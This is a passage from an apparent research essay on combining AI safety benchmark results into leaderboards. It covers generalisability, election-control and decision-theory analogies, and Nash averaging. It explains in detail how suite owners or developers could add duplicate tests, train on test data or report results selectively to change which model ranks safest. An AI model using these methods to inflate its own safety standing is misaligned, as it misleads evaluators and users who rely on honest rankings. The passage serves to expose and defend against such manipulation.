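The same problem recurs across suites. A classifier trained to predict ambiguous verdicts on AirBench also predicted them on HarmBench, with a balanced accuracy of .71, compared with .50 for guessing. Averaging the two suites could therefore repeat the error instead of cancelling it. The effect is probably smaller on leaderboards of larger models, which received far fewer ambiguous verdicts on AirBench.

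### Whether an average would survive a change of tests

Generalisability theory, another tool from educational testing, estimates how well an average score would hold up with a different set of tests. Its main measure is the generalisability coefficient:

G = model variance / (model variance + error variance)

Model variance is how much the models truly differ in their average over all tests of this kind. Error variance is how much the differences between their measured averages depend on the particular tests and conditions used. A value near 1 means that other tests would give similar results, and a value near 0 means that the average does little to predict results on other tests.

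*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the balance between refusing and answering. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps. The tests produced 60,112 scored answers. For the five models with complete results, G was .251, with a 95% interval from .000 to .879, so the average could be anywhere from almost useless to very reliable.

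The estimate also depended on which tests and data were used. Leaving out the sycophancy test raised G to .58, while including the faulty records that Gringras later excluded lowered it to .00. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the work as showing "near-zero" generalisability, but the October 2026 version doesn't support a conclusion that firm.

The interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the random variation, the largest share of any source. How a model compared with the others therefore depended heavily on the benchmark.

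Gringras projected that a design with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to .51. The calculation treats the benchmarks as separate samples from a wide range of possible tests. If several of the twelve were near-duplicates, they would reduce the error less than twelve distinct ones.

### Different risks or poor measurement

Low agreement has two possible explanations. The tests may measure separate risks, or they may measure the same risk badly.

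Some disagreements between tests clearly reflect different kinds of behaviour. Random errors pull a correlation towards zero, so they can't explain the strong negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. AgentDojo's ranking also stayed much the same across four workspaces with different tasks, so its disagreement with ODCV-Bench is unlikely to be only random error.

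If tests measure separate risks, adding more of them won't produce a single correct ranking, because averaging the scores requires a judgment about how much each risk should count. People who run leaderboards could report a separate score for each risk, or openly decide on the weights before combining the scores.

Other disagreements look more like poor measurement. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score 1.00 on AgentDojo and .00 on InjecAgent, although both tests measure prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to highly capable agents following every instruction, including injected ones. That doesn't explain why none of the 50 InjecAgent attacks succeeded against the same models. The two tests may use different kinds of attack, but readers wouldn't see that difference on a leaderboard that labelled both columns "prompt injection".

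The format of a question can also change which model looks safest. In a smaller experiment with five models, Gringras presented the same sycophancy questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. GPT-5.2 did best on multiple choice, resisting the user's opinion 57% of the time, compared with 42% for Claude Opus 4.6. On open-ended questions, Claude did best with 75%, compared with 60% for GPT-5.2. A judge model scored the open-ended answers but not the multiple-choice ones, so the change could come from the format, the scoring or both.

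If poor measurement is the problem, averaging scores across tests can help, but only if the tests don't share their errors. Repairing or dropping a faulty test would improve the ranking more than adding another like it.

A low correlation can't distinguish between these explanations on its own, because errors make related tests look less related:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

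A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. If two tests have a true correlation of .90 but each has a reliability of .50, their observed correlation will be about .45. Researchers could estimate reliability by repeating each test with new prompts, then check whether the ranking holds with a different scorer.

None of these studies deliberately added duplicate tests to a suite, so they don't measure how often duplicates change a real safety ranking. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are near-duplicates in that they rank models similarly, but they use different scorers. A leaderboard that dropped one would stop counting refusal twice, but would also lose a check on the other's scoring errors. Giving each half weight would avoid the double counting and keep the check.

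## Choosing tests in order to change the winner

Someone who decides which tests a leaderboard includes can choose them to put a particular model first. Similarly, an election organiser can register extra voters to help a favoured candidate, which voting theorists call *control by adding voters*.

### Adding tests as adding voters

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, asked how much computation such an organiser would need. In leaderboard terms, the organiser has a suite of tests, a pool of further tests and a favoured model, and must work out whether adding at most K tests from the pool can make that model the sole winner. The organiser knows how every test ranks the models but can't change any results. Real organisers would rarely know this much, so a problem that is hard under these assumptions should be at least as hard in practice.

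The difficulty depends on the voting rule. In the table, "easy" means a known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the election. "Hard" means NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most experts believe none exists.

| Rule | Making a chosen candidate win | Stopping a candidate from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
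| Condorcet | Hard | Easy |
| Approval | Hard | Easy |
| Borda | Hard | Easy |

Bartholdi and colleagues proved the first two results in the middle column. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) added approval voting and the last-column results for the first three rules. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (Zhou, Wang and Guo, 2024) summarises the results for Borda.

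Plurality voting counts only first places, so an organiser who favours one model can add tests on which that model is safest. A Condorcet winner has to beat every rival head to head, and an extra test may help the favoured model against one rival but hurt it against another, so the value of each test depends on which others the organiser adds. A developer who only wants to keep a competitor from being the Condorcet winner has an easier task, because the organiser can pick one rival to that competitor and add the tests that most favour that rival over it.

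### Why hardness offers little protection

NP-hardness describes the worst cases among large elections, as Bartholdi and colleagues stress, but leaderboards are small. Zhou and colleagues cite proofs that the Borda problem is manageable with few candidates. *Weighted Electoral Control* (2013) shows that the problem stays hard with only three candidates if voters have different weights, but also notes evidence that such barriers are weaker in practice than in theory.

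An organiser with a small pool of tests can try every combination. There are about 77 million ways to choose eight tests from the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, and an ordinary computer could rank a dozen models under each one within minutes. The organiser would first need every model's results on all 40 tests, which would cost far more than the search.

The theory also assumes a fixed pool of voters, while a suite owner can write new tests. If the favoured model is strictly safest on some test, the owner can repeat that test until the model ranks first, unless the leaderboard uses the worst-case rule.

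A model that isn't safest on any single test may still win if the owner copies several, as GPT-OSS-20B did in the five-model example. Under the mean, the owner needs to find a number c(t) ≥ 0 for each test t such that, for every rival B of the favoured model A,

c(1) × [u(B, 1) − u(A, 1)] + … + c(m) × [u(B, m) − u(A, m)] > 0

If such numbers exist, the owner can scale them up to large whole numbers and add that many copies of each test. The copies then outweigh the original suite, and A ranks first. Finding the numbers is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. The same method works for the mean win rate and pairwise majority, with points or head-to-head wins in place of unsafe rates. Finding the smallest number of copies may still be hard, but the owner only needs a number small enough not to look suspicious.

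### Who could tilt a suite

The owner of a suite has the most control over which model wins, but using it requires the leading models' results on the available tests or a good forecast of them. If the suite combines tests with an ordinal rule, the owner only needs to know which models are safer on each test. If it uses the mean, the owner also needs to know by how much. The owner could learn both by running draft tests on public models.

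The owner can also change the winner by drafting more tests than necessary and choosing which to keep. Suppose two models both have a true unsafe rate of .30, and the owner writes ten near-copies of a test with 50 prompts each. If the models' errors are independent, the measured difference between their unsafe rates will have a standard deviation of about .09 across copies. Keeping the five copies that most favour one model would make that model look about .07 safer on those copies.

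Developers choose which results to publish when they release a model, although they usually can't change an independent leaderboard. Knowing only their own results and their rivals' scores on the same tests, they can report several similar tests on which their model does well and leave out others.

A vendor that runs a leaderboard and also sells one of the ranked products has both kinds of control. It also knows how it trained its product, so it can predict which tests will favour that product without running them.

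Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the incentive with a simple model in which a firm can spend effort on influencing the weights of test items:

new weight = original weight + λ × effort × advantage

The last term shows whether the item favours the firm, and λ is how open the design process is to influence. The firm gains from a higher score, but interfering takes effort, so its incentive to interfere grows with λ and with the rewards attached to the score. Esposito and Zhang point out that the firm doesn't have to change the weights, because choosing which items to include or retire has the same effect. The model also covers duplicates, since adding a copy of a test doubles its weight. The model explains why firms might interfere but doesn't measure how often they do.

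A suite can also become unbalanced by accident, and this changes the ranking in the same way as deliberate selection. An owner might add whatever tests are popular or cheap to run, and a team that specialises in jailbreaks will probably write more jailbreak tests. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that designers under pressure for impressive results may pick examples that favour particular architectures, "intentionally or not". One decision can also add many columns. *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Bulteau, Chen and colleagues, 2014) studies elections in which each added voter brings a group of others, much as adding a benchmark with ten sub-scores can add ten columns.

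### Training on the tests is a different manipulation

A developer can also reach first place by training a model on the test data. Training changes that model's row of the score matrix, while copying a test adds a column and doesn't change any model. Searching training data for leaked questions therefore wouldn't reveal that a suite owner had added copies.

In their paper on rigging benchmarks, Gordienko and colleagues treat this kind of training as *shift bribery*, in which someone pays voters to move a candidate up their rankings. Each test is a voter with a fixed price, and paying that price moves the developer's model to the top of the test's ranking without reordering the other models. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest winning set of tests is NP-hard under the Borda count, and therefore under the mean win rate when no test has ties.

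They then calculated the exact minimum number of tasks each model's developer would have to train on to put that model first in two capability suites. The suites were BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models, and MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models. The table gives the median across models.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 tasks (92%) | 44.5 subjects (78%) |
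| Mean | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |

The calculation assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score and doesn't harm performance elsewhere, so real developers would probably need to train on more tasks.

The mean win rate was the hardest rule to beat by training in both suites, but it can still be easy to change by adding copies of a test. Suppose a leaderboard has 24 tests and thousands of models. The leader beats 97% of the other models on 23 tests but only 50% on the last one. The runner-up beats 90% of the other models on the 23 tests and all of them on the last.

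- A middling model that beats 50% of the others on every test would need training on 22 tests to reach first place.
- The runner-up would need training on 12 of the 23 tests.
- The suite owner could put the runner-up first by adding three copies of the last test.

Training the runner-up on a test raises its win rate by only .10, because it already ranks high on the other 23. The runner-up gains .50 on the leader with each copy of the last test.

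### Evidence of selective choice and reporting

There is no proven public case of anyone rigging a safety ranking by adding duplicate tests. Such a case would be hard to prove, because a suite might include five similar jailbreak tests to favor one model, out of habit or for lack of other tests. Researchers have demonstrated related attacks, though this doesn't show that anyone has used them. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding ten copies of a well-chosen model to a chat arena raised another model from 19th place to fourth.

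Most of the evidence of selective reporting concerns capability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which quotes the interview, also reports that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and kept this secret until it announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the benchmark. This shows that a company can fund a test of its own models without readers knowing, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI chose questions to suit its model.

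*GardenBench* (2026) describes how providers test a new model on many specialised benchmarks and can publish the good results without disclosing the rest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological risks with a reporting checklist called STREAM and found that the reports varied considerably between developers. Developers may have left out some details for security reasons, so an omission doesn't prove that a developer was hiding a bad result.

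*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for statistical signs that frontier labs train for the benchmarks they report or publish only flattering scores, and found no clear sign of either. It estimated models' capabilities once from benchmarks for which a frontier lab had published at least one result, and again from benchmarks for which none had. Either practice should make models look more capable on the first set, but the difference was not statistically significant when compared with differences between random halves of the benchmarks. This is weak reassurance for safety rankings, because the study covered capability rather than safety and one published result was enough to put a benchmark in the first set.

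### Benchmark design as a game

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) treat benchmarking as a Stackelberg game, in which the benchmark's designer first chooses how to evaluate the models and developers respond by deciding how much to train for that benchmark. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the extra training.

Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change alone. A developer just behind a rival gains by training enough to overtake it, which gives the rival a reason to respond. Their remedy is *tune-before-test*, in which the designer gives every model the same extra training on the task before scoring it. Under mild conditions, this produces a single equilibrium, in which no developer trains specially for the benchmark and the ranking matches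 the models' underlying quality. In a case study with 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

The designer in this game wants the ranking to be correct, so the game doesn't cover an owner with a favourite model. The remedy, tune-before-test, wouldn't correct for duplicates either. When models have several capabilities, Chen and colleagues combine them into one quality score with weights specific to the benchmark. Adding copies of a test changes those weights, and tune-before-test would then rank the models using the distorted weights.

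Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, also assume a well-meaning evaluator, who wants developers to work on more than the published tests. They prove that no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee this, but that drawing tests at random can broaden developers' efforts. Drawing few tests makes scores noisier, while drawing many reveals more about the pool each time. Random draws don't remove duplicates. If six of the ten tests in a pool are near-copies, about 60% of the tests drawn will be too. An earlier paper with the same main title, Laufer and colleagues' *Strategic Evaluation* (2023), allows for an evaluator whose aims differ from society's.

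Competition between developers may also make it easier to change the winner by copying tests. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that some developers' models keep distinct strengths while the top overall scores move closer together. Copied tests then have to close only a small gap in total score, while the gaps on individual tests stay large. In a January 2025 snapshot of HELM's MMLU leaderboard, cited by Oh (2026) in *Position*, the top two models differed by only .0007 in average accuracy across 57 subjects. Their total scores therefore differed by about .04, so adding one copy of any subject on which the runner-up led by more than that would have reversed their order.

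### What procedural rules can prevent

If owners fix the suite before they know the results, they can't select tests by outcome the way they could in the example of keeping five near-copies out of ten. The commitment also has to cover tests added or removed later. It works less well when owners can predict new models' results from those of earlier versions, and it doesn't prevent accidental duplicates.

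Publishing every test run, including those that the owner or developer left out of the final table, would expose selective reporting. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers can cherry-pick results partly because they rarely publish what others would need to replicate them. But publishing test questions lets developers train on them, so Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions private while publishing the methods and rules for running the benchmark. Outsiders then can't compare the questions, but can still look for near-duplicates if the owner publishes the full score matrix.

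Having someone other than the ranked developers own the test suite removes the most direct motive for choosing tests to change the winner. Funding also matters, as the FrontierMath case shows, and a benchmark's funders should be public from the start. Even an independent owner can produce an unbalanced suite by choosing popular tests that overlap.

Owners can also report how the ranking changes when they leave out each test in turn. Oh measured a related quantity called the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of tests whose removal reverses the order of two models. On ten leaderboards, removing at most a fifth of the tests could reverse between 32% and 75% of the pairs examined. Adding tests didn't necessarily help. On MMLU, comparisons were about as fragile with 57 subjects as with seven. Oh's explanation is that tests in the same benchmark often share sources and design choices, so they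 don't provide independent evidence.

Checking a ranking by leaving out one test at a time can fail completely when a suite contains duplicates. The table shows which of the five models ranks first by mean on the original four tests, and on those tests plus three copies of ODCV-Bench.

| Left out | First on the original suite | First with three added copies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
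| AgentHarm | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AgentDojo | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| InjecAgent | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| One ODCV-Bench column | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| All ODCV-Bench columns | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Qwen 3.5 Plus |

The suite with copies appears more stable than the original. Its leader stays first when any single column is removed, because at least three of the four ODCV-Bench columns remain. Removing all four together is the only way to see that the lead depends on one test.

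Owners should therefore leave out groups of related tests as well as single ones. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly removes each combination of benchmark and scaffold in turn from an agent leaderboard. The estimated share of variation due to the models changed little, with a standard deviation of about 11% of its average. For a safety suite, the groups could be tests of the same risk, tests with the same scorer, or tests with strongly correlated results. An owner could choose these groups to favour a particular model, so the rule for forming them should also be public before the results are.

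## Can a ranking rule ignore repeated tests altogether?

If repeated tests couldn't affect a ranking, evaluators wouldn't need to find and group them by hand. *Invariance to repeated tests* requires that adding a copy of a test leave the ranking unchanged. Tideman's axiom is similar, but it requires that adding copies of models not change the winner. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) list invariance to repeated tests in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* as a property that any evaluation method should have. They argue that if redundant tests can't bias the result, evaluators can include every available test, and the only downside is the extra computing time.

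Of the five rules applied to the five-model matrix, only the worst case meets the requirement. The other four are hard to fix because invariance conflicts with other properties that most people would want in a ranking rule.

### Why 99 tests can count for no more than one

Suppose a leaderboard compares two models, A and B, with a rule that has four properties:

1. It uses only the order of the models on each test.
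2. It treats tests alike, so it doesn't matter which test produced which result.
3. It treats models alike, so if A and B swap all their results, they also swap places.
4. It is invariant to repeated tests.

Suppose model A is safer on 99 tests and model B is safer on one. A rule that uses only the order of the models on each test can't distinguish between the 99 tests, so it counts them as copies. If the rule ignores copies, removing 98 of them leaves the ranking unchanged, with one test favouring A and one favouring B. Swapping the models' results still leaves one test on each side, so the ranking must stay the same if the rule treats tests alike. But the swap must also reverse the ranking if the rule treats models alike. Only a tie satisfies both conditions, so the rule must also rank A and B equally on the original 100 tests.

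Such a rule can therefore put A ahead of B only if B isn't safer on any test. This holds even if the 99 tests cover 99 different risks and have nothing in common except that A is safer on each.

In all ten pairs in the five-model matrix, each model does better than the other on at least one test. If the rule compares models two at a time, all five tie.

With more models, the ties may not form a consistent ranking. Among the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6's results differ from Gemini 3.1 Pro's only on ODCV-Bench, where Claude is safer, so any sensible rule should rank Claude higher. GPT-OSS-120B is safer than both on AgentDojo but less safe than both on AgentHarm, so it ties with both. But no ranking can place GPT-OSS-120B level with both Claude and Gemini while also placing Claude above Gemini.

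### Giving up one premise at a time

Allowing a rule to treat models unequally helps little. For example, a rule could keep the current leader in first place unless a rival is safer on every test. This might suit a company deciding whether to replace a model it already uses, but it only settles which model benefits from a tie, and the rule still treats 99 tests the same as one.

Dropping the requirement to treat tests equally is more useful, because a leaderboard can then give each test its own weight. But a copied test appears as a new column with a new name, so someone has to recognise it as a copy to stop it from adding weight.

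The argument also assumes that the order of A and B depends only on their own results. With three or more models, a rule could delete every column that exactly repeats another and then average the rest. This satisfies invariance, but other models can then affect the order of A and B, as in this invented example:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Sum with Tests 1 and 2 merged | Sum of all three tests |
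|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .10 | .10 | .20 | .30 | .40 |
| B | .20 | .20 | .05 | .25 | .45 |

If A and B are the only models, Tests 1 and 2 have identical scores, so the rule merges them and B ranks first. If a third model joins with .30 on Test 1 and .32 on Test 2, the scores no longer match, so the rule keeps both tests and A moves ahead of B. On a test with 50 cases, a difference of .02 is a single unsafe answer. Balduzzi and colleagues also ask that an evaluation method be robust to small changes in the data, and deleting exact repeats falls well short of that requirement.

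Deleting tests that rank the models in the same order has a similar weakness. Twelve models can be ranked in about 479 million ways without ties, so even two tests of the same risk will rarely agree on all twelve places.

The remaining premise is that the rule uses only the order of the models on each test. Dropping this premise allows rules that satisfy invariance without tying almost every pair of models, but these rules have drawbacks of their own.

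### Voters who can vote more than once

Researchers who study online voting have reached much the same result in a different way. Online, one person can open several accounts and vote with each. A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter ever benefits from casting extra votes, whether identical or different. It satisfies *participation* if no voter ever benefits from not voting.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every rule that has both properties and treats all candidates alike. The rules may use chance. Each has the following form, where k is a fixed probability:

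- With probability k, the rule picks a candidate at random.
- With probability 1 − k, it draws two candidates at random. If every vote prefers the same one of the two, that candidate wins. Otherwise, a fair coin decides between them.

Under any of these rules, each of the five models in the matrix would have a 20% chance of winning, because tests disagree about every pair. With n models, even one that was safest on every test would have at most a 2/n chance of winning, because it can win only if the rule draws it, either alone or as part of a pair. That limit is 40% with five models and about 17% with twelve.

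False-name-proofness is weaker than invariance because it prohibits only changes that benefit the person casting the extra vote. With two candidates, however, false-name-proofness and participation together imply invariance. If A already has at least one vote, another vote for A can't lower A's chances, because of participation, and can't raise them, because of false-name-proofness. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) note that the best such rule for two candidates flips a coin even when 100 people vote for one and a single person votes for the other.

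The dishonest voter corresponds to whoever adds tests to help a model, since a test itself has no stake in the result. That person may already control several tests in the suite, and would then have more ways to change the result than a voter who starts with one honest vote.

### Tests as possible states of the world

Decision theorists came across the same axiom when they studied choices under *ignorance*, where the outcome depends on the state of the world and nobody knows how probable each state is. They write the problem as a table with a row for each option, a column for each state, and entries that measure how bad each outcome is. A score matrix is such a table, with models as the options, tests as the states and unsafe rates as the entries.

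The mathematician John Milnor examined criteria for such choices in *Games Against Nature* (1951). The version published in 1954 includes an axiom called *column duplication*, under which splitting a state into two identical ones must not change how the options rank. Cordone (2024), in *Decision-making under ignorance*, illustrates it by splitting the state "day of the week" into Monday, Tuesday and so on. Listing AgentDojo's workspaces as separate columns splits a state in the same way, except that the workspaces' results differ slightly.

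Cordone's lecture compares the main criteria on this axiom and several others. Three of those properties separate the criteria:

| Criterion | Unaffected by copied columns | Order of two models unaffected by other models | Unaffected if one test's scores all rise equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal-weight average | No | Yes | Yes |

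The *Hurwicz criterion* combines a model's highest and lowest unsafe rates, with a number ρ between 0 and 1 for how pessimistic the decision-maker is:

Hurwicz(A) = ρ × highest rate of A + (1 − ρ) × lowest rate of A

*Minimax regret* measures how far a model falls short of the safest model on each test, and ranks models by their largest shortfall:

regret(A) = the largest value, over all tests t, of u(A, t) − lowest rate of any model on t

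The table applies these criteria to the five-model matrix, with ρ = .6. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Worst case | Hurwicz | Regret | Regret without Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | .50 | .30 | .24 | .12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .55 | .33 | .21 | .15 |
| Grok 4.20 | .74 | .45 | .70 | .70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | .60 | .60 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | .60 | .60 | .60 |

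Adding exact copies of a test changes none of these values. But minimax regret ranks GPT-OSS-20B first with Claude Opus 4.6 on the leaderboard, and Qwen 3.5 Plus first if Claude is removed. Claude has the best rate on ODCV-Bench, .12. Without it, the best rate is GPT-5.4's .24, which halves Qwen's largest shortfall. Using minimax regret to stop suite owners from copying tests would therefore let developers change the winner by entering or withdrawing models.

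Rankings by worst case or by the Hurwicz criterion can change with how strictly each test is scored. If a harsher scorer added .30 to every model's rate on ODCV-Bench, GPT-OSS-20B's worst result would be .63 and Qwen 3.5 Plus's would be .66, so the two would swap places in the worst-case ranking. The ranking by equal-weight average would stay the same.

### Why only the best and worst results can count

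The Hurwicz criterion ignores everything between a model's best and worst results, and so must a large class of invariant rules. The proof is by Arrow and Hurwicz, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, first published in 1972. As Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, states the theorem, it applies to any rule that meets these conditions:

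- It gives a consistent ranking, and the order of two models doesn't depend on which others are present.
- A model that is at least as safe as another on every test never ranks below it.
- The rule treats tests alike.
- Copied tests don't change the ranking.

Under these conditions, two models with the same highest and the same lowest unsafe rate must tie. A blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), gives a short proof that works with any numbers. Suppose that A scores .10 and .60 on two tests and B scores .60 and .10. They tie because the rule treats tests alike. Now copy the first test:

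| Model | Test 1 | Copy of Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .10 | .10 | .60 |
| B | .60 | .60 | .10 |

Invariance keeps the two models tied, even though one has one bad result in three and the other has two. Because the rule treats tests alike, A also ties with a third model that scores .10, .60 and .60 in that order. Suppose a fourth model scores .10 on the first test, .60 on the third, and anything in between on the second. It is at least as safe as the third model on every test, and A is at least as safe as the fourth on every test. The fourth model must therefore tie with both, whatever its middle score.

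This proof uses the scores themselves, so even a rule that uses more than the order of the models can't count how many tests produced each score. In a suite of 40 tests, a model that scores .60 on one test and .01 on the other 39 would tie with a model that scores .60 on 39 tests and .01 on one.

The tie between A and the third model also violates a stronger dominance condition, which requires A to rank strictly higher because it is as safe on two of the tests and safer on the other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can satisfy this stronger condition together with invariance, consistency, equal treatment of tests and independence from other options. *Leximin* is one possible repair. It breaks ties on the worst result by comparing the second-worst, and so on. It satisfies the stronger dominance condition, but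 copying a test can change its rankings. In the example above, A and B tie before the copy, but A ranks higher afterward because B then has two scores of .60.

Critics object to the equal-weight average because its results depend on how finely someone divides up the states. Gustafsson concludes that this objection would also rule out every other rule that meets the other four conditions, since their results depend on the division too. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Gustafsson is answering, asks why someone who knows nothing about the states should treat duplicates as separate and equally probable. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), a follow-up to the blog post, agrees with Gustafsson and drops the axiom so that results between the extremes can count again.

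A theorem also supports the equal-weight average. According to Maskin, Milnor proved that it is the only criterion that ranks options consistently and independently of other options, prefers an option that is better in every state, treats states alike, and keeps the same ranking when one state becomes equally better or worse for every option. For a leaderboard, protecting the ranking from a uniformly harsher scorer therefore leads to the plain mean, instead of the extreme scores that protection from copied tests leads to.

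### Where the comparison with decision theory strains

Only one state of the world turns out to be real, so someone who doesn't know which it will be might reasonably look only at the worst one. But a model in use can face harmful requests, planted instructions and pressure to meet targets on the same day, so its users have reason to care how many of its results are bad. A ranking rule that meets the Arrow–Hurwicz conditions does not use that number.

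Arrow and Hurwicz also intended their conditions for complete ignorance, where no information singles out any state and there is no fixed list of states. A leaderboard's makers always know more than this, because they can read the prompts, inspect the scoring and find out which tests came from the same source.

The criteria also require costs that are comparable across states, which unsafe rates on different tests may not be.

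Maskin connects this theory to voting by interpreting each state as a person and the utility of an outcome as that person's welfare. Treating states equally then means treating people equally, and column duplication becomes much harder to defend, because a policy's effect on a thousand people in identical circumstances would count no more than its effect on one.

### Should a ranking ignore repetition?

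Lanctot and colleagues reject invariance partly because it rules out repeating a test to give it more weight. They want evaluators to choose the weights according to what the ranking is for. For example, a hospital that lets an agent read patients' email might reasonably want prompt injection tests to count double.

But the hospital can use weights for that instead of copies. Entering AgentDojo twice in the four-test suite gives the same means as entering it once with a weight of .40 and giving the other three tests .20 each. Qwen 3.5 Plus, for example, gets .28 either way. Explicit weights are easier for readers to notice and question than two columns with different names.

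Explicit weights also allow a weaker requirement, which is that the ranking should stay the same when a test is split into identical copies whose weights add up to the original weight. The weighted mean, weighted mean win rate and weighted pairwise majority all meet this requirement. The number of columns then doesn't affect the ranking by itself, and the evaluator can still make one risk count more than another.

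The more serious objection to ignoring repeated tests is that repeated agreement can be real evidence. Suppose each of ten tests has a 60% chance of identifying the safer of two models, their errors are independent, and A and B seemed equally likely to be safer beforehand. If nine tests favour A and one favours B, the odds that A is safer are (.6/.4)⁸, or about 26 to 1, a probability of .96. If the nine are copies of a single test, there is only one independent result on each side, and the probability is .50.

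A rule that uses only the order of the models receives the same data whether the nine tests are copies or independent. An invariant rule treats them as copies, so it discards good evidence if they are independent, while majority voting treats them as independent and is overconfident if they are copies. Score sizes help identify exact copies, since two separate tests will seldom give every model identical scores, but the scores can't distinguish shared errors from real agreement.

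Full invariance to repeated tests is therefore too strong a requirement for a general safety ranking. Duplicates should lose their extra influence because they add no information. Deciding whether a test adds information requires knowing how it was made and how its errors relate to those of other tests.

### Scores, content or control

One way to protect a leaderboard from repeated tests is to use the size of the scores, as worst-case ranking does. Worst-case ranking works well if a single severe weakness is enough to make a model unacceptable, but it doesn't protect against near-copies. Nash averaging, which derives test weights from a game between models and tests, also uses score sizes, and adding copies of a test doesn't change its results. As with minimax regret, other models can influence how two models compare.

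Using the tests' content is more promising for suites that cover several risks. Suite makers can group tests that share prompts, scorers or risks and divide one weight among the tests in each group, or they can calculate weights from a measure of similarity. Either method no longer treats tests equally, so the ranking depends on whether the grouping or similarity measure is sound.

The third option is to keep a rule that counts tests and control who can add them. Wagman and Conitzer show how much a cost for each extra vote can help. In their model, the first vote is free and each further vote costs c, measured as a fraction of what the voter gains if the favoured candidate wins. When both of two candidates have votes and A is ahead, the best false-name-proof rule gives A this chance of winning:

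chance of A = ½ + c × (A's lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

With c = .15, a lead of two votes gives A an 80% chance of winning, and a lead of four makes A certain to win. At c = .50 or more, the rule is the same as ordinary majority voting. For any positive c, the chance that the majority's candidate wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

For a leaderboard, c would be the cost of getting another test accepted, divided by the value of first place. If a test cost $50,000 and first place were worth $1 million, c would be 0.05, and a model would need a lead of ten tests before the rule could safely declare it the winner. Splitting an existing test into several columns costs almost nothing, so the cost protects the ranking only if an independent body must approve every new column.

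The protection is also weaker if several people share the cost. Wagman and Conitzer found that when c = .10 and between a third and two-thirds of voters prefer A, the best rule that withstands cost-sharing groups picks the minority's candidate at least 40% of the time as the number of voters grows. Companies that benefit from the same kind of test could fund new tests together, which is another reason to disclose who paid for each test.

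## Weighting tests through a game between models and tests

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which calculates a weight for each test by treating evaluation as a game between someone who picks models and someone who picks tests. Repeating a test does not change its results, and it achieves this without using only extreme scores.

### How the game sets the weights

The model player wants a low unsafe rate and chooses a mix of models, meaning a probability for each one. The test player wants a high unsafe rate and chooses a mix of tests. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. The test player's probabilities then become the test weights:

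Nash average(A) = w(1) × u(A, 1) + … + w(m) × u(A, m)

These weights make the lowest Nash average of any model as high as possible. The model player uses only models with that lowest average, so every model in the mix ties for first place.

In the five-model matrix, the test player ends up using only AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, and the model player uses only Qwen 3.5 Plus and Grok 4.20. The weight w on AgentDojo must give those two models the same average:

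.50w + .36(1 − w) = .40w + .67(1 − w), so w = .31/.41 ≈ .756

ODCV-Bench gets the other .244. Similarly, the probability p of choosing Qwen must make the two tests equally harsh:

.50p + .40(1 − p) = .36p + .67(1 − p), so p = .27/.41 ≈ .659

Against this mix of models, the test player would get an unsafe rate of only .279 from AgentHarm and .007 from InjecAgent, compared with .466 from the two tests in use. AgentHarm and InjecAgent therefore get zero weight.

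| Model | Plain mean | Nash average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | .225 | .466 |
| Grok 4.20 | .4575 | .466 |
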